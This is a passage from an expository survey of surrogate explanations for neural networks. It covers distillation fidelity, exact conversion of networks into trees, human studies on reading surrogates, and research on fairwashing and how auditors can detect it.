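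All of these students were neural networks. Soft decision trees also learn by gradient descent, so they may have similar difficulties in addition to their limited size. CART has a different weakness, because it chooses each split without considering the splits below it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a survey, reports that several studies found trees from an exact search to be a few percentage points more accurate on new data than greedily grown ones. It also notes that the same search could use a teacher's outputs instead of true labels. Some of the disagreement between a network and a CART surrogate may therefore come from CART's greedy search rather than the tree's size.

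Training on true labels as well as soft ones is another avoidable source of disagreement. In Stanton and colleagues' experiments with single teachers, this made students more accurate without improving agreement. With ensemble teachers, a weight of 0.1 on the true labels helped slightly, and most larger weights reduced both accuracy and agreement. Frosst and Hinton trained their MNIST tree on both kinds of label.

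### Agreement in later experiments

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, tested how the amount of training data affects distillation. They trained pairs of students with the same design on the same fraction of the teacher's data, one using the teacher's soft labels and the other using the true labels. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, the distilled student was 60.8% accurate and the student trained on true labels 35.4%. With all the data, distillation improved accuracy by only 2.1 points. Label smoothing improved accuracy by less than one point whatever the amount of data, so distillation's gain cannot have come from softer targets alone.

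These larger gains in accuracy came with larger gains in agreement, although agreement never reached 100%. Lanzillotta and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of distillation comes with closer imitation of the teacher, which they present as a revision of the 2021 findings.

Part of this correlation arises because accuracy limits agreement. A network trained on all of CIFAR-100 was 74.4% accurate. A teacher with that accuracy can agree on at most 61% of inputs with a student that is 35.4% accurate, but on up to 86% with one that is 60.8% accurate. Any method that made the weak student much more accurate could therefore raise its agreement too. Lanzillotta and colleagues subtract the agreement of the student trained on true labels, but this does not remove the effect, because that student is also less accurate. A student trained with an unrelated teacher would be a better control.

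*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) studied language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters that learned from larger teacher models. Distillation raised the smallest models' average accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to about ten points. But on all six sets of mathematical problems, the students' performance correlated negatively with how often they gave the same final answers as their teachers. The correlation was statistically significant on two sets, at −0.63 and −0.37. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes the correlation in mathematics as insignificant.

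### When a faithful surrogate is wrong about the task

A surrogate can also match a network closely yet be a poor guide to the problem the network was meant to solve. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted one linear formula to the network's predictions and, for comparison, another to the real costs.

| Model | $R^2$ with the network's predictions | $R^2$ with the real costs |
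|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1 | 0.87 |
| Linear formula fitted to the real costs | not reported | 0.78 |
| Linear formula fitted to the network | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but predicted the real costs less well than the directly fitted formula, so somebody who wanted to understand insurance costs would have done better to use that formula.

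The surrogate came second, as expected. Least squares finds the linear formula closest to its target, so on a large enough sample no other linear formula can predict the real costs better than the one fitted to them. The surrogate is fitted to the network's predictions instead, so it can match that formula only if the network's errors have no linear pattern.

The size of the difference is harder to explain. If these were exact least-squares fits on one large population, the difference of 0.11 would be the part of the network's error that a linear correction could remove. The network's total error on the same scale is 0.13, so the correction would raise its $R^2$ from 0.87 to 0.98, which seems implausibly high. Part of the difference may therefore come from a small test set or from details of the fitting.

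In a second experiment, Eshbaugh varied the population instead, training a network to predict house prices in middle-income areas of California and testing it in areas with very low and very high incomes. The linear surrogate's fidelity to the network ($R^2$) was about 0.65 in both the middle- and high-income areas, but 0.29 in the low-income areas. The surrogate's typical error in predicting real prices was 0.20 larger than the network's in the middle-income areas and 0.09 smaller in the high-income areas, where the network had become less reliable.

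A faithful surrogate repeats the network's mistakes, which should lower the surrogate's $R^2$ with the real costs, so these results don't count against using a surrogate to describe a network. They do limit what a reader can conclude from the surrogate about the world. A surrogate with a high fidelity score may also lack whatever made the network worth using. The insurance network beat the direct linear formula because it had learned something nonlinear, which a linear surrogate cannot represent.

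### Networks rewritten exactly as trees

For some networks, a tree can match the network's answer on every input. One example is a network with two inputs, two ReLU hidden units and two classes, A and B. The hidden units compute $u_1 = x_1 - x_2$ and $u_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 1$, and each outputs its result, or zero if the result is negative. The score for A is the first unit's output, and the score for B is the second unit's output plus 0.5.

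| $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Score for A | Score for B | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not positive | not positive | 0 | 0.5 | B |
| not positive | positive | 0 | $x_1+x_2-0.5$ | B |
| positive | not positive | $x_1-x_2$ | 0.5 | A if $x_1-x_2 > 0.5$, otherwise B |
| positive | positive | $x_1-x_2$ | $x_1+x_2-0.5$ | A if $x_2 < 0.25$, otherwise B |

A tree can test whether $u_1$ is positive, then whether $u_2$ is positive, and then make the comparison in the last column where one is needed. This tree has five inner nodes and six leaves, and its answer always matches the network's.

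*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to networks with several hidden layers. At each node, the algorithm looks for a hidden unit that is positive for some of the inputs reaching the node and not for others, and splits on it. When no such unit is left, every score is a linear function of the input, and the algorithm splits by comparing the scores of two classes. It creates a leaf when one class has the highest score for every input that can reach the node.

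The cost is the size of the tree. Twenty hidden units have $2^{20}$ combinations of signs, or about a million. If the network has few inputs, most of these combinations cannot occur. With two inputs, each unit in a single hidden layer changes sign along a straight line, and 20 lines divide a plane into at most 211 regions. For $h$ units and $n$ inputs, the largest possible number of regions is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{h}{i}$$

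With four inputs and 20 units, this is 6,196. With 20 inputs or more, all of the million combinations can occur.

Earlier exact methods could produce trees whose size grew exponentially with the width $h$ of the hidden layers. Chang and colleagues state that their method keeps the growth polynomial by leaving out impossible branches. The polynomial can still grow very quickly, because for a single hidden layer the highest power of $h$ is the number of inputs. This is manageable for a controller with two or four inputs but not for an image with 784 pixels.

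They tested their method on two small control tasks, driving a car up a hill and balancing a pole on a cart. They wanted to prove properties of the controllers automatically, and the trees made these proofs up to 21 times faster for the car and twice as fast for the pole. A tree can be useful for such proofs even if it is too large for a person to read.

Each leaf in these trees stores only the winning class. The trees therefore agree perfectly with the network on the winning class, but they lose the soft labels, so the KL divergence is infinite. If each leaf stored the network's linear formulas for the scores, the trees would preserve the soft labels.

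### How hard it is to find a faithful tree

Most surrogates have to match their teacher only on a finite sample of inputs. Requiring a match on every possible input makes the problem much harder for many kinds of model. But checking whether two single trees always agree is easy. Each leaf of one tree is compared with each leaf of the other to find pairs that cover some of the same inputs but give different answers. For two trees with eight leaves each, this takes 64 comparisons.

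But a forest of 100 such trees has up to $8^{100}$ combinations of leaves, a number with 91 digits. The 2026 survey reports a proof by Vidal and Schiffer that deciding whether a single tree always agrees with a given ensemble is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof covers tree ensembles, not neural networks. As a compromise, the survey suggests requiring an exact match only in regions where realistic inputs occur.

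Boix-Adserà defines a distillation algorithm as one that takes a neural network's parameters and a random sample of inputs and, with probability at least $1-\delta$, produces a simpler model that disagrees with the network on at most a share $\epsilon$ of inputs. If the algorithm can use only the network's outputs, distillation into a small tree is NP-hard, even when the network computes exactly such a tree. TREPAN and the methods that followed it use only outputs, which helps explain why they rely on greedy heuristics.

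An algorithm that also has access to the network's hidden units may do much better. Boix-Adserà assumes that the inputs are lists of yes-or-no features, that the network computes a small tree without representing it explicitly, and that the hidden units encode the tree's intermediate steps. Specifically, for every path that starts at the root, some weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs, with weights that are not too large, must equal 1 if the input meets all the conditions on the path and 0 otherwise. This last assumption is a version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent meaningful features as directions in their internal activations.

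The algorithm uses this assumption to avoid searching every possible path. It tests whether a linear formula can recover a combination of conditions from the hidden units. If so, it keeps the combination and tries adding one more condition. It then builds the tree from the combinations it has kept. With 100 features, there are about 1.3 million combinations of three conditions. But a tree with 11 nodes has only 11 paths from the root, counting the empty one, so if few other combinations pass the test, the algorithm tries only about 2,200 extensions.

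Boix-Adserà proves that this takes polynomial time if every combination of features is equally likely. For other input distributions, the time can grow exponentially with the depth of the tree, so the method is efficient only for shallow trees. In his experiments, the algorithm recovered trees from deep networks he had trained to compute trees, so the assumption can hold in such networks. The theorem does not cover how well a tree can describe a network that computes something other than a tree, as most image classifiers presumably do.

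Boix-Adserà also considers how many sampled inputs distillation needs when computing time does not matter. If perfect distillation from one class of models to another is possible, the number is proportional to $\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon$. The number needed for a simple check of a finished tree scales the same way. If the tree disagrees with the network on 1% of inputs, the probability of finding no disagreement in 300 random inputs is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. A repeatable tree can require far more inputs, tens of thousands per node, because many different trees may all be faithful enough.

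If no tree in the chosen class matches the network, the aim is to find the closest one. This can take many more samples than when a match exists, and for some classes of models no finite number is enough.

### The same outputs from a different computation

The small network with classes A and B and its exact tree agree on every input, but they reach their answers differently. The network always computes both hidden units and both scores. The tree tests one condition at a time and compares the scores only when $u_1$ is positive. Even perfect fidelity therefore does not show that a network follows the steps in its surrogate.

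Researchers who examined the internals of trained networks also found that outputs and internal processing can vary separately. Stanton and colleagues started some students from their teacher's initial random parameters. This made the students' internal activations slightly more similar to the teacher's on average, but agreement stayed at 77%. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that distilled image classifiers resembled their teachers internally more than networks trained on true labels did. In language models, distillation often weakened the internal resemblance, even though it improved the students' predictions when data were scarce.

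Ramesh and colleagues compared the worked solutions that student and teacher models wrote for mathematical problems. Distillation made the students' wording more like the teachers', but closer wording did not correlate significantly with better performance on any of the six sets of problems. A written solution is an output, so even identical wording would not prove that two models computed the answer in the same way.

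A surrogate can also agree with the network on the whole test set while relying on different features. Similarly, a detector that responds to roads can be mistaken for a wheel detector if wheels and roads always appear together in the test photographs. More photographs of the same kind would not reveal the difference, but a photograph of a car indoors might.

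## Do the summaries help people judge a network, and can they mislead?

A surrogate can match a network closely and still give people the wrong idea of it. They may misread an accurate tree, or correctly read a tree that omits behaviour they would object to. Fidelity scores don't measure either problem, so some researchers have tested surrogates on people.

### Can people read a surrogate tree correctly?

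Bastani and colleagues tested their extracted trees on 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. In one task, the students saw two surrogates for the researchers' random forest for predicting diabetes risk: a decision tree with 31 nodes and a rule list (a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the answer). Five questions tested whether the students could, for example, work out how a surrogate classified a certain kind of patient or identify the patients for whom smoking mattered.

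The students answered more accurately with the tree (p = 0.02), even though it was much larger than the rule list. To answer one question, they had to notice that only the first three lines of the rule list mattered for patients who took arthritis medication. Only 65% of the students got it right, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree. In a second task, on the pole-balancing controller, the students answered three questions with a 15-node tree and with a decision set, which is a set of if-then rules in no fixed order. The difference was not statistically significant.

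*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) cites work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showing that longer explanations make it harder for people to work out a model's output. The diabetes task suggests that layout can matter more than length, at least for trees of this size.

All the questions were about the surrogate, so the study shows that people with technical training can follow such a tree, but not that it helps them judge the forest. Bastani and colleagues checked separately whether the correct answers were also true of the forest. For the four diabetes questions they could check, all four of the tree's answers were true of the forest, as were three of the rule list's. The students also saw only one tree, chosen at random, although extracting another from the same forest could have given a noticeably different tree.

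None of these tasks involved a map of soft labels. The evidence for DarkSight's maps consists of readings by Xu and colleagues, who designed the method and may see more in the maps than a newcomer would. A study could give some participants a DarkSight map and others a confusion matrix, then ask both groups which classes the network confuses most often. On CIFAR-10, the group with the matrix might well answer more accurately, because the most prominent link on the map is not the network's most common confusion.

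### Faults that a tree revealed

The diabetes tree did help an expert find a fault in the forest. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree assigned a low risk to those who had any of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, and a high risk to the rest. A physician told Bastani and colleagues that these diagnoses had no known connection with diabetes, and suggested that patients who had one had probably seen a doctor in the past year, who might have recommended preventive measures. The data fitted this explanation, since patients in this group with no earlier doctor's visits had a higher risk than those with an earlier visit. A hospital that used the forest to allocate preventive care might therefore withdraw that care from the patients it was helping.

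A ranking of features by overall importance would not have shown this pattern. Abdominal pain had a correlation of +0.008 with high risk across all patients, but −0.098 among those over 50 with high cholesterol. None of the features in this part of the tree were among the forest's 40 most important.

The tree for the pole-balancing controller revealed another fault. The controller's decisions depended on the cart's position along the track, which should make no difference. Bastani and colleagues attribute this to the simulation, which always started the cart in a similar place. The controller might therefore fail if the cart started elsewhere.

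These examples show what an attentive reader can find, but not how often readers find such faults or how often a tree suggests faults that the model doesn't have. The diabetes forest was also a weak model, with an F1 score of 0.24. Classifying every patient as high risk would have scored 0.21 if 12% of the test patients had diabetes, as in the full data set.

### An explanation that leaves out race

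Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to mislead people with a high-fidelity surrogate. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail by American courts, and a model predicted whether each defendant would flee or commit another crime. The participants were law students who knew at least something about bail decisions. In a preliminary survey, 47 of them chose which of 37 features such a model should and should not use. They most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

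Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender but neither of the two criminal-record features. They also built three surrogates for it. Each of 41 participants saw either the model or one surrogate and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
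|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with all four features | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of the four | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with the preferred features | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

About ten people saw each version, so 9.1% probably means one person out of eleven. Even with such small groups, a difference as large as that between the top and bottom rows would arise by chance only about once in a thousand experiments. In their written reasons, participants also referred mainly to whether race and gender appeared. They trusted the misleading surrogates even though they had been warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

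The "black box" in this experiment was a set of readable rules, so some participants could judge it directly. The method for building the surrogates used only the rules' outputs, so it could also be applied to a neural network.

### Why leaving out a feature costs so little fidelity

A surrogate can omit a feature and still reproduce its effect if other features carry the same information. Suppose a network decides on loans using only an applicant's ethnic group, and postcodes identify the group correctly for 97% of applicants. A tree that splits on postcode can then agree with the network 97% of the time without using ethnicity. If postcodes identified the group for every applicant, the tree could have perfect fidelity.

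Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a more general result. Let $e$ be the disagreement between the model and its best unrestricted surrogate. Let $r$ be the share of inputs on which the model disagrees with the best alternative model that avoids the forbidden features. Finally, let $s$ be the extra disagreement that arises when a surrogate for this alternative must avoid them too. A surrogate without the forbidden features then exists whose disagreement with the original model is at most

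$$e + 2r + s$$

The term $r$ counts twice because the proof moves from the original model to the alternative and back. If $e$ and $r$ are each 1% and $s$ is 0.5%, a surrogate that hides the forbidden features can still have a fidelity of at least 96.5%.

Correlated features can also make a model look worse than it is. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate that included race to COMPAS, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may be related to race only through age and criminal history. The features a surrogate uses are therefore weak evidence of which features the model uses.

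### Fairwashing

The surrogates in the bail experiment copied nearly all of the model's decisions, so their predictions would still have shown any large difference in how the model treated two groups. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that a surrogate can also hide such differences. In their scenario, customers demand an explanation of a company's decisions, and the company looks for a surrogate that is fairer than its model. The researchers measured unfairness by the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions.

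Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches for rule lists with a low value of

$$(1-\beta)\times\text{disagreement} + \beta\times\text{gap} + \lambda K$$

where $K$ is the number of rules, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the importance of fairness and brevity. It produces 50 rule lists for each setting, from which the company can choose. In a test that predicted incomes, the model was a random forest with a gap of 0.13 between men and women. The chosen rule list had a gap of 0.058 and agreed with the forest on 90.8% of people. On data about reoffending, the gap fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but fidelity was only 74.8%.

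Even a low rate of disagreement can hide a large gap. For example, a network might decide 1,000 loan applications, and a surrogate might copy every decision except 40 rejections in the smaller group, which it changes to approvals.

| | Group A (750 people) | Group B (250 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Network approves | 300 (40%) | 60 (24%) |
| Surrogate approves | 300 (40%) | 100 (40%) |
| Agreement | 100% | 84% |

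The surrogate removes the entire 16-point gap and still agrees with the network on 96% of applications. In general, if the smaller group makes up a share $m$ of the population, a surrogate that disagrees with the network on a share $d$ of cases can hide a gap of up to $d/m$. Whether a simple surrogate can change the decisions needed to hide the gap depends on the features, and it is easier when some of them indicate group membership.

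A follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), tested deep networks and three kinds of tree ensemble as the models to be explained. The table gives the network's accuracy and its gap in favourable predictions. The last column gives a minimum fidelity for logistic regressions, a kind of linear surrogate, that were less than half as unfair as the model they explained. Their fidelity was above this figure for every model and all four fairness measures in the study.

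| Data | Groups | Network's accuracy | Network's gap | Surrogates' fidelity, above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | women and men | 85% | 0.16 | 92% |
| Bank marketing | aged 30–60 and others | 91% | 0.09 | 96% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | African-American and Caucasian | 68% | 0.28 | 81% |
| Credit default | women and men | 81% | 0.03 | 90% |

Some of these percentages may be high mainly because one answer is much more common than the other, and a surrogate that always gave the common answer would have no gap. But the fairwashed surrogates were nearly as faithful as surrogates fitted without a fairness requirement, so checking for low fidelity would not have detected them.

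Testing the misleading surrogates on new people did not reliably expose them, because their fidelity and unfairness were usually similar on data the company had not used. A company could also update its model and keep the same misleading explanation, because the surrogates worked for other models too. One surrogate built for a deep network on the income data agreed with that network on 95% of people and with three models of other kinds on 93% to 95%.

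A company may not need a special algorithm to mislead people with explanations. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) points out that different explanation methods often disagree, so the provider can choose the most convenient result. A bank that favours one demographic group could tell a rejected applicant that doubling their income would have secured the loan, without mentioning that belonging to the other group would have too. Surrogate trees offer a similar choice when repeated extraction gives many different trees with about the same fidelity.

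### Checking fidelity group by group

The loan example also suggests a way to detect fairwashing, since the surrogate agreed with the network on 100% of group A but only 84% of group B. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test called FRAUD-Detect that compares a surrogate's errors in the two groups. For each group, it calculates how often the surrogate approves people whom the model approved and how often it approves people whom the model rejected, then measures the difference between the groups with a KL divergence. In the loan example, the surrogate approves 21% of the people in group B whom the network rejected and none of those in group A, which gives a divergence of 0.24. The auditor only needs to query the surrogate, because customers can supply the decisions they received from the model.

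The test has to allow for some difference between a model and an honest surrogate. Suppose the surrogate approves a share $T$ of the people whom the model approves and a share $F$ of those whom it rejects, with the same values in both groups. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the model's approval rates, the surrogate's gap is

$$\big(F + (T-F)p_A\big) - \big(F + (T-F)p_B\big) = (T-F)(p_A - p_B)$$

With $T = 0.90$ and $F = 0.05$, a gap of 0.20 in the model becomes 0.17 in the surrogate. An imperfect surrogate can therefore understate unfairness unintentionally, so a smaller gap alone doesn't prove dishonesty.

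In the experiments, stronger fairwashing produced larger divergences. For a decision tree that explained a random forest on the COMPAS data, halving the tree's gap quadrupled the divergence. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues also considered a company that knows about the test and keeps the divergence below the limit. With a limit of 0.2, such a company could present a surrogate with no gap for a model with a gap of 0.214. With a limit of 0.1, the smallest gap it could achieve was 0.107, which still hides half of the unfairness. Lowering the limit further would increase the risk of accusing honest companies.

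Comparing fidelity across groups would also miss some surrogates like those in the bail experiment. If postcode identifies ethnicity perfectly, a tree that uses postcode in place of ethnicity has perfect fidelity in every group. An auditor who can query the network could change only an applicant's recorded ethnicity and see whether the decision changes. This would reveal direct use of ethnicity, but not discrimination through postcode.

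Query access helps only if the company answers truthfully. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) looks for inconsistencies that arise when a company alters its model's answers to pass a fairness audit. On the income data, its test detected the manipulation 80% of the time when the company changed answers at random within the protected group, and 57% of the time when the company shifted the model's scores instead.

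### Several surrogates and questions from the user

An auditor can also compare many surrogates instead of accepting the one a company provides. Aïvodji and colleagues propose measuring the range of unfairness among all surrogates above a given level of fidelity. If the range is narrow and close to the model's own unfairness, the company can do little to mislead by choosing a favourable surrogate. If the range includes surrogates with almost no unfairness, a fair-looking surrogate is poor evidence that the model is fair. For surrogates of deep networks, the range was wider on the income data than on the COMPAS data, consistent with the finding that fairwashing was easier on the income data.

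Lakkaraju and Bastani had six law students, who had not taken part in the main experiment, explore the bail model with an interactive tool. The students could request different explanations, such as one organised by race and gender. Only one of the six trusted the model. This is close to the 9.1% among people who saw the model itself, but six people are too few for a reliable estimate.

*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes a more recent tool that lets users query a decision tree, including one that serves as a surrogate for another model. The tool translates each path through the tree into a set of linear inequalities, and users can add their own conditions. In one example, a tree predicts that a cup of water is liquid if the room temperature plus the warming from a heater is between 0 and 100 degrees. If a user sets the room temperature to −10 degrees and leaves the heater's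 contribution open, the tool can work out that the water is liquid when the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. It can also find the smallest change to an input that would alter the tree's prediction, and users can base further queries on its answers.

State and colleagues stress that these answers apply to the original model only if the surrogate has high fidelity. Even then, questioning a misleading surrogate may not show that it is misleading. If a tree uses postcode in place of ethnicity, changing an applicant's ethnicity won't change the tree's answer, even if it changes the network's. The tool in the bail experiment had an advantage because it could fit a new explanation to the model when a user asked about race. With a fixed surrogate tree, it is sensible to run the suggested inputs through the network as well.

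### Should an interpretable model replace the network?

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand directly, such as small trees, rule lists and simple scoring systems. If a surrogate agrees with a model 90% of the time, it wrongly describes the other 10% of decisions, and even when it agrees, it can mislead by using different features from the model. Using a surrogate also gives an organisation two models to check for faults instead of one. Rudin prefers to call most such explanations "summaries of predictions".

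She also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, at least when the data are tables of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, but being able to interpret the results and correct the data led to significant improvements. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules had similar error rates to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three.

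Rudin therefore suggests banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Her objection about the 10% is less serious for someone who can run both models and see which decisions the surrogate gets wrong. A harder problem is that agreement between the models doesn't show why the network made a decision. Her claim about accuracy is more convincing for tabular data than for images. She acknowledges that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but she believes designers can build some forms of it into a network. Wan and colleagues' retrained trees of classes partly support this, although they leave the earlier layers unexplained.

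The case for surrogates is strongest when a network is already in use and the person examining it cannot replace it. An auditor or journalist may see only a model's decisions, and Rudin herself thinks only policy can remove the obstacle posed by companies' profits from secret models. Bastani and colleagues add that interpretable models are often less accurate, whereas a surrogate lets a data scientist keep the complex model and still look for its faults.

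Rudin accepts that surrogates can help find faults. She describes a medical network that learned to use the word "portable" printed on X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine, not the patient's condition. In her view, an interpretable model, or even a black box with an explanation, would have exposed the problem.
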